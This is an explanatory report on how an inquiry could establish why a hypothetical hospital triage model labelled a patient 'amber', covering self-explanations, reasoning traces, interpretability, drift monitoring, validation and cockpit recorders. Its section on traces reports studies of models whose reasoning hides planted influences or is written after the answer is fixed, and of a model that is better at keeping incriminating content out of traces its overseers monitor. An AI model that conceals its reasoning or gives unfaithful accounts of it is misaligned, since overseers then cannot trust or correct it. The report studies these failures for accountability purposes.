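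gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11 and 37%. They also helped more than explanations from outside models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged access to their own workings.

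That access is limited. Depending on the model, 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so not all of their explanations were given afterwards, as one in an inquiry would be. The gain also measures how well an explanation describes the model's habits, whereas an inquiry concerns one output. The results do support using a self-explanation as a lead. If the model now attributes "amber" to a temperature of only 37.9, the investigator can rerun the notes with the correct 39.7, see whether the label changes, and treat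 that result, rather than the self-explanation, as the evidence.

### Traces and planted hints

A saved trace has an advantage over a self-explanation because it dates from before the outcome and the model processed it when writing the answer. It can still mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways this happens and a test for each. A model may write reasons for an answer that was already fixed when it finished reading the question. Researchers look for this by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. Alternatively, the model may need to write something to reach the answer, even though the words do not reflect the computation. Researchers can detect this by removing or altering parts of the trace and checking whether performance falls as expected. The exact wording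 may also carry information that a human reader cannot see, in which case performance drops when someone paraphrases the trace.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used planted hints on 12 open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. It then answered them again with each of six hints towards a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key supposedly obtained without authorisation. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. (The sixth only changed the order of the options.)

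Finally, Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge of whether each trace acknowledged the hint. Young compared its judgments with those from a search for telltale phrases backed by a panel of three other language models.

| Model | Traces acknowledging the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
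| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B has the seventh-highest rate by one method but the highest by the other. The wording of the hints probably matters too. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's much higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 may be partly due to more explicit hints, so the two studies do not show that traces have improved. Acknowledgement also varied with the type of hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, traces acknowledged the unauthorised answer key in 79.4% of cases,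 but a claim that the model had given the same answer before in only 35.5%.

An organisation that saves only the final answer loses most of this information. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

A hospital's triage model would probably look up much of its information in patient records, and the results for information obtained this way are less encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The information was either included in the user's message or fetched by a software tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw emails, notes and browsing history. The researchers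 then counted how many of the answers that followed the preference had a reasoning trace recording a decision to tailor the answer to it.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came through the tool than when it came in the user's message, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. They also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. These results concern political preferences and may not apply to medical facts, but a triage model that reads old records through a tool would be getting its information by the route that left the least complete traces.

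The experiments test whether a trace mentions one cause that the researchers planted, so these percentages are not the probability that a particular trace is faithful. In a real case, nobody knows in advance which causes to look for. A trace could also mention the decisive fact alongside other reasons that made no difference.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Some reasoning traces continue long after the model has settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the network's internal activity to estimate whether the model had committed to the correct answer, and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. The two matched at only 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal estimate had already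 settled while the trace continued with apparent deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps hardly changed the accuracy of the final answers.

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the two matched at about 90% of steps on a test of general knowledge and 4% on a test of planning. The method also tracks only the probability of one answer, so it may miss something the later steps do.

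In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They tried to predict each final answer from the model's internal activity just before the first word of its reasoning. On most tasks, their predictions scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of the two answers.

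They then pushed the internal activity in the direction associated with the opposite answer. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. The traces changed to fit the new answer. In one, the model supported it by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A reader who saw only that trace would conclude that this factual error had caused the wrong answer, but the researchers' push had caused the wrong answer, and the error came afterwards.

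The models in this experiment were not trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues did the same with a reasoning model, the pushes seldom changed its answer. The finding is therefore better supported for quick judgements by small models than for long reasoning by current ones.

### When the model needs the trace

Traces are more trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without them. Most of the models tested by Cox and colleagues did better on logical deduction problems with a trace than without one. On these problems, predictions made before the trace scored only 0.69 to 0.88, so the models apparently did much of their reasoning while writing it.

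Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a reasoning trace affected the model's answer. They cut the trace off just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. They then did the same with the step included. The difference between the two proportions is the step's contribution. On the hardest competition mathematics problems, almost every response had at least one step with a clear effect. Fewer responses did on easier problems. This fits earlier studies the paper cites, which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well.

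However, readers cannot easily tell which steps were important. While solving a geometry problem, the model twice stopped to consider whether it had made an error. The first check did not change the probability of its final answer, but the second, which looked much the same, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models trying to identify the important steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the researchers estimated was possible. An investigator would have to do the reruns, which requires the original model and a way to restart it in the middle of a trace.

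Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict this defence of traces, because internal commitment and written answer matched less well where traces improved accuracy more. But the two studies measure different things. A model might need the first ten steps of its trace to find the answer and then write another twenty that it doesn't need. The trace would be necessary for finding the answer, but most of it would be a poor guide to when the answer was formed.

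Triage may not need a reasoning trace, since choosing one of a few labels from a short set of notes looks more like a quick yes-or-no judgement than competition mathematics. An investigator can check by running the model with its reasoning switched off. If it still writes "amber" nearly every time, it didn't need the trace to choose that label, although the trace might still have influenced the original decision.

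The number of tasks that models can do without writing a trace is also growing. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra, as cited by Davies and Bearman, the range of tasks the model can complete without a trace "is greatly expanded". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acknowledges that the model's traces are less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model is better at controlling what it writes in them and less likely to include incriminating information.

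The evidence from developers is mixed. OpenAI based its concerns largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning traces of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than those of past models but still legible and informative. In Anthropic's internal tests, unfaithful reasoning has become less common in more powerful models. As Davies and Bearman report, none of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. An investigator therefore cannot look up how far to trust a particular model's traces.

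A hospital may not have the original trace. If it rents access to a model, it might have saved only a summary, which could leave out a sentence the inquiry needs. Developers have reasons to withhold the raw text, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman want developers to give the raw text to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

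### Measuring activity inside the network

A factor that a trace or self-explanation leaves out may still have influenced the model's output, so some researchers examine the network directly. They may test whether they can read a particular fact from its internal activity, look for the few components that account for most of an effect, or copy activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Circuit discovery uses such methods to find a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly explains a certain behaviour.

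This work requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which a hospital that rents access to a model doesn't have. It usually also requires rerunning the model, because systems don't ordinarily save their internal activity.

The analyst has to choose many settings, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the findings depend on them. The study had GPT-2 small, an early language model, complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven settings, including what to put in place of a component's normal activity, how to score the effect and how large a circuit to accept. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend it.

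A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement located the behaviour in the early, middle or late layers of the network and classified the circuit by size. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Mahale compared these statements in pairs and found that 73.2% of the pairs differed. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Two experts could therefore give a coroner contradictory statements without either having made a mistake.

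The 73.2% figure compares complete sets of choices, which may differ in several settings at once, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Circuits of equal size also agreed with each other more often than random ones did, so the method's results are not purely random. The study covers one small model and one task, and how larger models would compare is unknown. It also gives every combination equal weight, whereas analysts probably favour a few familiar settings and would disagree less often.

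Mahale proposes that analysts list all the settings that a competent person could defend, run the analysis with each, and report what proportion give the same finding. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% would have to agree. In the study, agreement on the most common statement was about 40%. The proposal would suit an inquiry because a coroner could apply it without deciding which expert chose the right settings.

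Agreement among analysts would still not be enough. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a companion paper, points out that evidence can be perfectly stable and track the wrong thing. Eftekharizadeh's study contains an example of such evidence, which looks like proof that an explanation drew on the real cause. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the expert's opinion, so Eftekharizadeh looked for signs that the models had used it anyway. In one model, a pattern of internal activity indicated very accurately which option the expert had favoured, and altering that pattern affected the computation of the explanation.

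But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, so that the pattern could no longer represent the expert's opinion, the pattern still produced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on what the expert had said. Another model passed one of the tests, but that result is hard to interpret because the alterations being compared were of unequal size. The study does not establish whether the explanations had any access to the real cause.

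A comparison with random patterns of similar shape would not have exposed the problem. Cox and colleagues used a comparison of that general kind, which is a reason for some caution about their experiment, although reversing an answer in the intended direction is a more specific effect.

### What the saved trace can prove

Suppose the hospital did save the full trace, in which the model wrote that the patient had a mild fever of 37.9°C and no sign of sepsis, and so could wait. If the log is reliable, it proves that the model produced this text at the recorded time, before anyone knew the patient's outcome. The trace is also good evidence that the model received the wrong temperature, which the investigator can confirm from the logged input.

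The trace does not prove that the mild fever caused the label. The model might have written "amber" for almost any patient with the same complaint and then listed whatever in the notes supported it. The hospital also can't use the trace to prove that an unmentioned factor, such as the patient's ethnicity, had no influence. Young's experiment alone produced thousands of traces in which the model did not acknowledge the hint that had changed its answer.

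To find out whether the temperature mattered, the investigator needs the preserved model and many reruns, because a single run could differ by chance. If the model writes "amber" in 90 of 100 runs with the original notes and in 15 of 100 with the temperature corrected, the typing error made this patient much more likely to be labelled "amber". If it writes "amber" 90 times in both cases, the fever made little difference, however prominent it is in the trace. To test whether the written reasoning affects the label, the investigator can also correct the temperature in the trace alone and let the model finish from there. These results describe how the model tends to respond to these notes, but the original run might have been an exception.

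An unfaithful trace can still matter to the inquiry. If the nurse's screen displayed the reasoning below the label, the nurse may have read that there was no sign of sepsis just before sending the patient home. That sentence could have influenced the nurse even if it played no part in the model's choice of "amber".

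## What can monitoring and model review show about a single decision?

Suppose the supplier updated the triage model in March, about five weeks before the patient arrived. According to the hospital's monitoring, the model rated 4% of patients too low before the update and 6% afterwards. The family could offer these figures as proof that the update caused the "amber" label, and the hospital could reply with a certificate recording that independent experts had validated the model. Both sides would be using evidence about thousands of outputs to settle a question about this patient's label.

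### What monitoring measures

A hospital can do some monitoring before it knows how the patients fared, because this uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Drift is a change in either over time. Measuring error rates takes longer, since the hospital has to compare each output with what turned out to be wrong with the patient.

| Measure | Example in the triage case | Requires patients' outcomes? |
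|---|---|---|
| Input drift | More patients over 75, or more records with no temperature | No |
| Output drift | The model labels 30% of patients amber, up from 20% | No |
| Error rate | The proportion of patients rated too low | Yes |
| Difference between groups | The error rate for patients who come by ambulance, compared with the rest | Yes |

The most common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use on their credit-scoring models. An analyst sorts cases into categories and compares each category's share now, pⱼ, with its share in a reference period, qⱼ:

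PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose 50% of the hospital's emergency patients used to be under 50, 30% were between 50 and 74, and 20% were 75 or over. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The youngest group contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 to the PSI, the middle group contributes nothing, and the oldest contributes 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, so the PSI is about 0.063. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as little change, and one of 0.25 or more counts as a significant change that requires action. The hospital's software would therefore raise no alarm, although the oldest group's share has grown by half.

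These levels are only a convention. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper level at 0.2. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, argues that neither level has a statistical basis, because the amount of change to expect by chance depends on the number of cases and categories. Ba builds on an earlier correction that multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. The result is then compared with a standard statistical threshold, which is 5.99 for three categories and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

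With 100 patients in each period, the hospital's 0.063 becomes 3.1, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, it becomes 31, which is very unlikely to be chance. With only 50 in each, the PSI would pass the customary level of 0.1 in roughly 29% of comparisons even if nothing had changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) also points out that the PSI becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the periods.

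A real shift in the patients' ages wouldn't mean that the model had become worse, since it might rate older patients well. The ages could also stay the same while a fault in some other input made the scores wrong.

### Why error rates arrive late

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. The outcome was typically known after 24 to 72 hours for a system that predicted whether patients would deteriorate, 3 to 14 days for one that predicted sepsis, and 2 to 8 weeks for one that supported diagnosis.

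Sometimes an expert also has to judge each case by hand, so organisations check only a sample. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a system for detecting diabetic eye disease at Aravind Eye Hospital using about 1% of the photographs.

The hospital then needs enough cases to tell a real rise from chance. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 4% to 6%. The usual approximation for the number of cases in each period is

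n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A hospital that can confirm the outcomes of 100 patients a week would need more than four months of data after the update. To detect the same rise in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it would need about three and a half years.

The outcomes can also be misleading. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how clinicians act on a prediction to prevent the predicted harm, which changes the outcome used to judge the model. If the model rates a patient red and early antibiotics prevent sepsis, the hospital may count a correct warning as a false alarm. The hospital may also never learn that the model rated a patient's risk too low, for example if the patient goes home with an amber label, later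 collapses and is taken to a different hospital.

### A sepsis model that nobody changed

One of the systems in Kopanitsa's study resembles the invented triage model. It estimated sepsis risk in the emergency department and on the wards, and produced about 410,000 outputs for 26,000 patients. Its performance declined even though nobody changed the model, its thresholds or its intended use during the study.

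| Period | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, before deployment | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| First six months of use | 0.79 | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| After six months | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.41 |

The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It hardly changed in the first six months. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often sepsis occurred, got worse much sooner. The ideal calibration slope is 1 and the ideal intercept is 0. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

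If the slope and intercept describe a single curve, a predicted risk of 62% in the last period corresponded to an actual risk of about 48%, and a predicted risk of 2% to about 4%. The model had come to overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones. Someone who knew only that the model had drifted could not say whether a particular patient's score was likely to be too high or too low.

The decline in calibration was associated more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in the patients' demographics. The inputs that went missing more often included recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. These associations come from one organisation and do not establish the cause. But they would give an inquiry good reason to ask whether its own patient's temperature had reached the model by the time it computed the score, which only the log of that case could show.

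Some researchers want monitoring to assess individual cases too. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes using an additional set of models to estimate, for each scan, how far a doctor can rely on software that looks for bleeding in the brain. If a hospital saved those estimates, a low one would be evidence that the software's result for that patient was doubtful at the time, although the result could still have been correct.

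### From an error rate to one patient

Since the March update, the triage model has rated 60 of every 1,000 patients too low. Without the update, it would have rated 40 too low. If the update only added errors and corrected none, those 40 patients are among the 60, and the update caused the other 20 errors. If nothing else is known about a patient who was rated too low, the probability that the update caused the error is therefore 20/60, or one third, so the error would more likely than not have happened anyway.

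This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the update corrected nothing. Updates usually fix some errors and introduce others. If this one fixed all 40 of the old errors and introduced 60 new ones, the hospital's figures would still be 4% and 6%, but the update would be responsible for every later error. The figures are compatible with the update being responsible for anywhere from one third to all of the later errors.

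The answer also depends on which patients the analyst groups together. Suppose a quarter of patients come by ambulance, and the update raised their error rate from 4% to 12% but left everyone else's at 4%. The overall rate is still 6%. On the original assumption, the update caused two thirds of the errors among ambulance patients and none of the errors among other patients. A family would therefore have a much stronger case than the overall figures suggest if their relative came by ambulance, and no case otherwise.

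The share of errors caused by the model also depends on what the hospital should have done instead. The one-third figure compares the updated model with the old one. If the hospital should have stopped using the model, the right comparison is with nurses working alone. If nurses alone would have rated only 1.5% of patients too low, and the model again added errors without preventing any, then the model caused three quarters of the errors.

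Much of this reasoning from error rates is unnecessary if the hospital has kept the patient's input and both versions of the model. An investigator can then run the old version on that input. Whatever the error rates were, the update changed this patient's label if the old version returns red where the new one returned amber, and didn't change it if both return amber. With a language model, the investigator would have to compare many runs of each version.

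### How courts treat such probabilities

US courts have long faced the same problem in cases about drugs, implants and chemicals. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in an earlier edition of a manual for judges, distinguishes general causation from specific causation. General causation is whether a substance can cause a disease, and specific causation is whether it caused the disease in a particular person. Epidemiology mainly addresses general causation. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues) explains that someone who sues over a toxic exposure has to prove both kinds of causation.

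The usual standard of proof is a probability of more than 50%. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein on how regulators and courts differ. A regulator may restrict a toxic substance even if it is very unlikely to cause harm, but a court must find that the defendant probably caused the injury.

The 1994 edition of the judges' manual, which Tortini also quotes, expressed this standard as a relative risk greater than 2.0. Relative risk is the rate of disease with the exposure divided by the rate without it. At exactly 2.0, half of the cases among exposed people would have happened anyway. The triage update raised the error rate from 4% to 6%, a relative risk of 1.5, so on the overall figures the family would not meet the standard, which would require an error rate above 8%.

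Not all courts have adopted this threshold. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists a 2001 decision in which a federal court in New York required a relative risk above two, and a 2005 decision in which an appeal court discussed the requirement without ruling on it. Later editions of the manual warned that the calculation can be unreliable when an exposure makes a disease start earlier, although Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this. Timing would also complicate a triage case, because a wrong label usually delays treatment for an illness the patient already has.

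None of these decisions concerned software, so it is uncertain how a court would apply them to a model update. But Weinstein's contrast applies well to the hospital's own choices. A rise in errors from 4% to 6% could be ample reason to withdraw the update, even if it could never prove that the update harmed a particular patient.

### What monitoring can prove

Monitoring is much better evidence about a model's history than about a single decision. It can help establish when a fault began, though usually only roughly. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tested a monitor that compared 30-day windows of scans with earlier ones. It used 10 March 2020, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, as a proxy for the start of a real change. The monitor missed the change in 27 of the 479 windows counted from that date, but in none of the 449 counted from 30 days later. The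 early windows still included scans from before the change, which diluted it. A monthly chart could therefore date a fault several weeks too late, so an inquiry should check it against the supplier's record of updates.

Once the hospital has a start date, it can work out which cases to reopen. If the model has rated 5,000 patients since the update, it probably rated about 300 of them too low. The error rate doesn't identify those patients, but if the hospital has kept the inputs, it can run both versions of the model on all 5,000 and begin with the patients whose label changed.

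The most important use of monitoring in deciding who is responsible for the harm is often to prove notice, meaning that an organisation knew about a danger or had information that should have alerted it. In a negligence claim, this can decide whether the organisation is liable. Suppose an analyst emailed the hospital's safety lead about a rise in errors two weeks before the patient arrived. The inquiry would ask why the model was still running and whether anyone had warned the nurses. If the first analysis came two months after the visit, the hospital could say that it hadn't known, and the dispute would be about whether it should have.

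At 100 confirmed outcomes a week, the hospital would have had about 500 cases five weeks after the update. Comparing those with 500 cases from before the update, it had only about a 31% chance of detecting the rise. The lack of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that the model was working properly, but it supports the hospital's claim that its error figures contained no clear warning.

Other information might have warned the hospital sooner. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and late data were visible as soon as the model ran, before outcomes were known. A single nurse's complaint could also be enough to put a hospital on notice, even without statistics.

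The supplier may have known more than the hospital, since it can see problems at many sites. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, requires manufacturers of medical devices to monitor how their devices perform and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. If the triage model were a medical device, the supplier's reports would show some of what it knew and when.

Organisations have an incentive not to monitor their models, because monitoring can produce evidence that they knew of a fault. That incentive is weaker where the test covers what an organisation should have known as well as what it knew, because a court or regulator can then criticise it for failing to look. Published guidance on monitoring helps to show what a careful organisation would have done.

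### Validation, approval and audit

The hospital's validation certificate has a similar limit. Validation normally happens before a model's first use, on data from other patients, so it can show that the hospital or supplier took care over the model, but not that the 0.62 was right for this patient. If the model rated 96% of patients in the validation study correctly, the certificate is also evidence that it rated 4% incorrectly.

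Banks have the most developed practice of reviewing models. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced guidance that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as assessing the model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. The people who challenge a model should have enough expertise and independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Internal audit generally checks whether the bank carries out these practices rigorously, without repeating the validation. A clean audit is therefore evidence about the reviewers' work, and is less direct evidence than the validation itself about any individual loan.

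The regulators write, "Even with sound modeling practices and rigorous validation, material model risk can remain." They also warn that an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it. Similarly, if the developers had validated the amber label only for waiting in the department, the certificate would not support using it to send patients home.

A bank that buys a model may not get the code, data or methods behind it, but the regulators still expect the bank, or an outside party, to validate it. An outside validator who has only the supplier's test results cannot establish much more than the supplier did, so an inquiry should find out what the validator examined.

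The new guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time.

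Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope, so it doesn't cover a language model that assesses loan applications. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such models. In the meantime, a bank that uses one has to choose controls for it under the bank's general risk management.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI in medical devices that covers a product's whole life. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor a device after it goes on sale. But the FDA generally doesn't require such a plan in a 510(k) submission, the route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It may make monitoring a condition of approval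 for devices that go through full premarket approval. A US hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has reviewed a monitoring plan for an authorised device.

The draft also calls for results from subgroups, such as patients of different ages or with disease of different severity, because good overall results can hide poor ones in a particular group. These results are the part of a validation file most specific to an individual patient. If the study showed that the triage model missed a third of sepsis cases among patients with this patient's symptoms, the family would have strong evidence that the supplier knew of the weakness. A study with only four such patients would provide very little evidence either way about how the model performs on them.

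An approval can also cover versions of a model developed after the regulator granted it. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes this guidance as nonbinding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that manufacturers must make the changes exactly as planned.

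The date on the hospital's certificate therefore matters. If the experts validated the model in January, they tested a different version from the one that rated the patient in April. The inquiry would need the supplier's own tests of the March update, and evidence of who at the hospital, if anyone, checked them before the new version went live.

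## What does a record of the output shown to a person establish?

The nurse in the triage case saw the words "amber, review within four hours", but not the validation certificate, the monitoring charts or the calculation behind the 0.62. The argument for treating a record of those words as central evidence has four steps.

1. The nurse acted on the shown output, together with what the nurse could see and hear of the patient.
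2. Whether it was reasonable to send the patient home depends on what the nurse knew, or could have found out, at the time.
3. The nurse had no access to the model's internal process, and this screen did not even display the score.
4. Of all the evidence about the system, the shown output is therefore the closest to the nurse's decision.

What the nurse "could have found out" includes more than the words on the screen. If one click would have opened the score and the list of inputs, an inquiry can fairly ask why the nurse didn't click. A nurse who had learned in training that amber patients must stay in the department also had a reason not to send one home.

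The third step doesn't hold for every system, because some software displays a ranking of inputs or a few sentences of reasoning beside the label, and these are part of the output shown. An explanation that an expert produces for the inquiry a year later is not part of that output, even if it is accurate, because the nurse could not have acted on it.

The conclusion also applies only to the human decision. If the family complains that the supplier sold a model that scores sepsis patients too low, the inputs, the model and its error rates matter far more than what the screen showed.

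### Why an explanation of 0.62 does not explain "amber"

Suppose an expert correctly explains that the mistyped temperature lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.62. The patient was labelled amber because someone had also set the boundary between amber and red above that score, say at 0.65. With a boundary of 0.60, the patient would have been labelled red, and the expert's explanation of the score would have been the same. An inquiry therefore cannot establish from that explanation alone why the nurse saw amber rather than red.

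The "amber" label also did not show that the score of 0.62 was close to the red boundary. A nurse who saw only the label could not tell 0.62 from 0.45. Seeing the score might have prompted a cautious nurse to take the temperature again. An inquiry that had the score but no record of the screen might criticise the nurse for ignoring a nearly red score that the nurse never saw.

Sometimes the shown output contradicts the model output. In each of these variations on the case, an investigator who had only the model output would misjudge what the nurse did.

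| Model output | Shown output | Cause | What the model output alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81, which counts as red | "Amber" | A colleague had corrected the temperature, but the nurse's screen had not refreshed | The nurse sent a red patient home |
| 0.81, which counts as red | "Amber" | The nurse had another patient's record open | The nurse sent a red patient home |
| 0.62, which counts as amber | "Red" | A hospital rule turns every patient with chest pain red | The nurse followed the system |
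| 0.62, which counts as amber | Nothing | The result arrived after the patient had left | The nurse followed the system |

An explanation method would not reveal any of these causes.

### Air France 447

Aviation investigators usually have far better records than a hospital would, and even they have struggled to establish what a person saw. Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. Shortly after 02:00 UTC the next day, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, now flying by hand, raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

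The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigators, draws on both flight recorders, which search teams recovered almost two years after the crash. One held the last two hours of cockpit sound, and the other stored about 1,300 kinds of flight data.

The investigators still couldn't simply look up the speed on the flying pilot's display, because he was sitting on the right and the data recorder stored the speed from the left-hand display. The recorder switched to the right-hand value only when the left-hand one was invalid, and nothing in the data marked the switch.

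To reconstruct the right-hand display, the BEA combined the recorder's data with fault messages from the aircraft's guidance computers and maintenance messages the aircraft transmitted. It concluded that the right-hand probe froze at about 2:10:04 and was permanently clear no later than 2:10:46. Two patterns of icing between those times fitted the evidence, and the BEA could not determine which was more likely. The speed on that display is therefore only partly known for about 42 seconds, during which the aircraft began the climb that ended in the stall.

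The investigators had a similar problem with the flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's display that indicate which way to steer. The recorder stored whether the bars were visible but not where they were, so the investigators had to calculate their position, and for some seconds they could establish only an upper limit. The position mattered because the bars disappeared and reappeared several times. When they came back four seconds before the long stall warning began, they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose slightly, but he needed to lower it. The BEA thought the bars had probably influenced him.

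The case also illustrates how information inside a system can differ from information on a screen. The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured airspeeds disagreed, but no message clearly told the pilots so. The messages they received described the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Someone who examined only the computers would find that they had detected the fault correctly, and might blame the pilots for ignoring it. The reconstructed messages showed that the pilots had never received that diagnosis.

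Even this reconstruction assumed that the pilots had not cleared any messages from the screen. The screen had only seven lines, and pilots had to clear the first messages to see any that did not fit. The investigators could not tell whether the pilots had cleared any.

### Cockpit image recorders

The BEA recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, require passenger aircraft to carry a recorder that films the whole instrument panel. It wanted very strict rules to keep the images confidential. It also asked the European and US regulators to require recorders to store the position of the flight director bars and the flight information on the right-hand display.

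The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, had already called for image recorders to film the cockpit in 2000. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, TSB (2003), made a similar recommendation after the crash of a Swissair jet off Nova Scotia, in which a fire had led the pilots to lose control.

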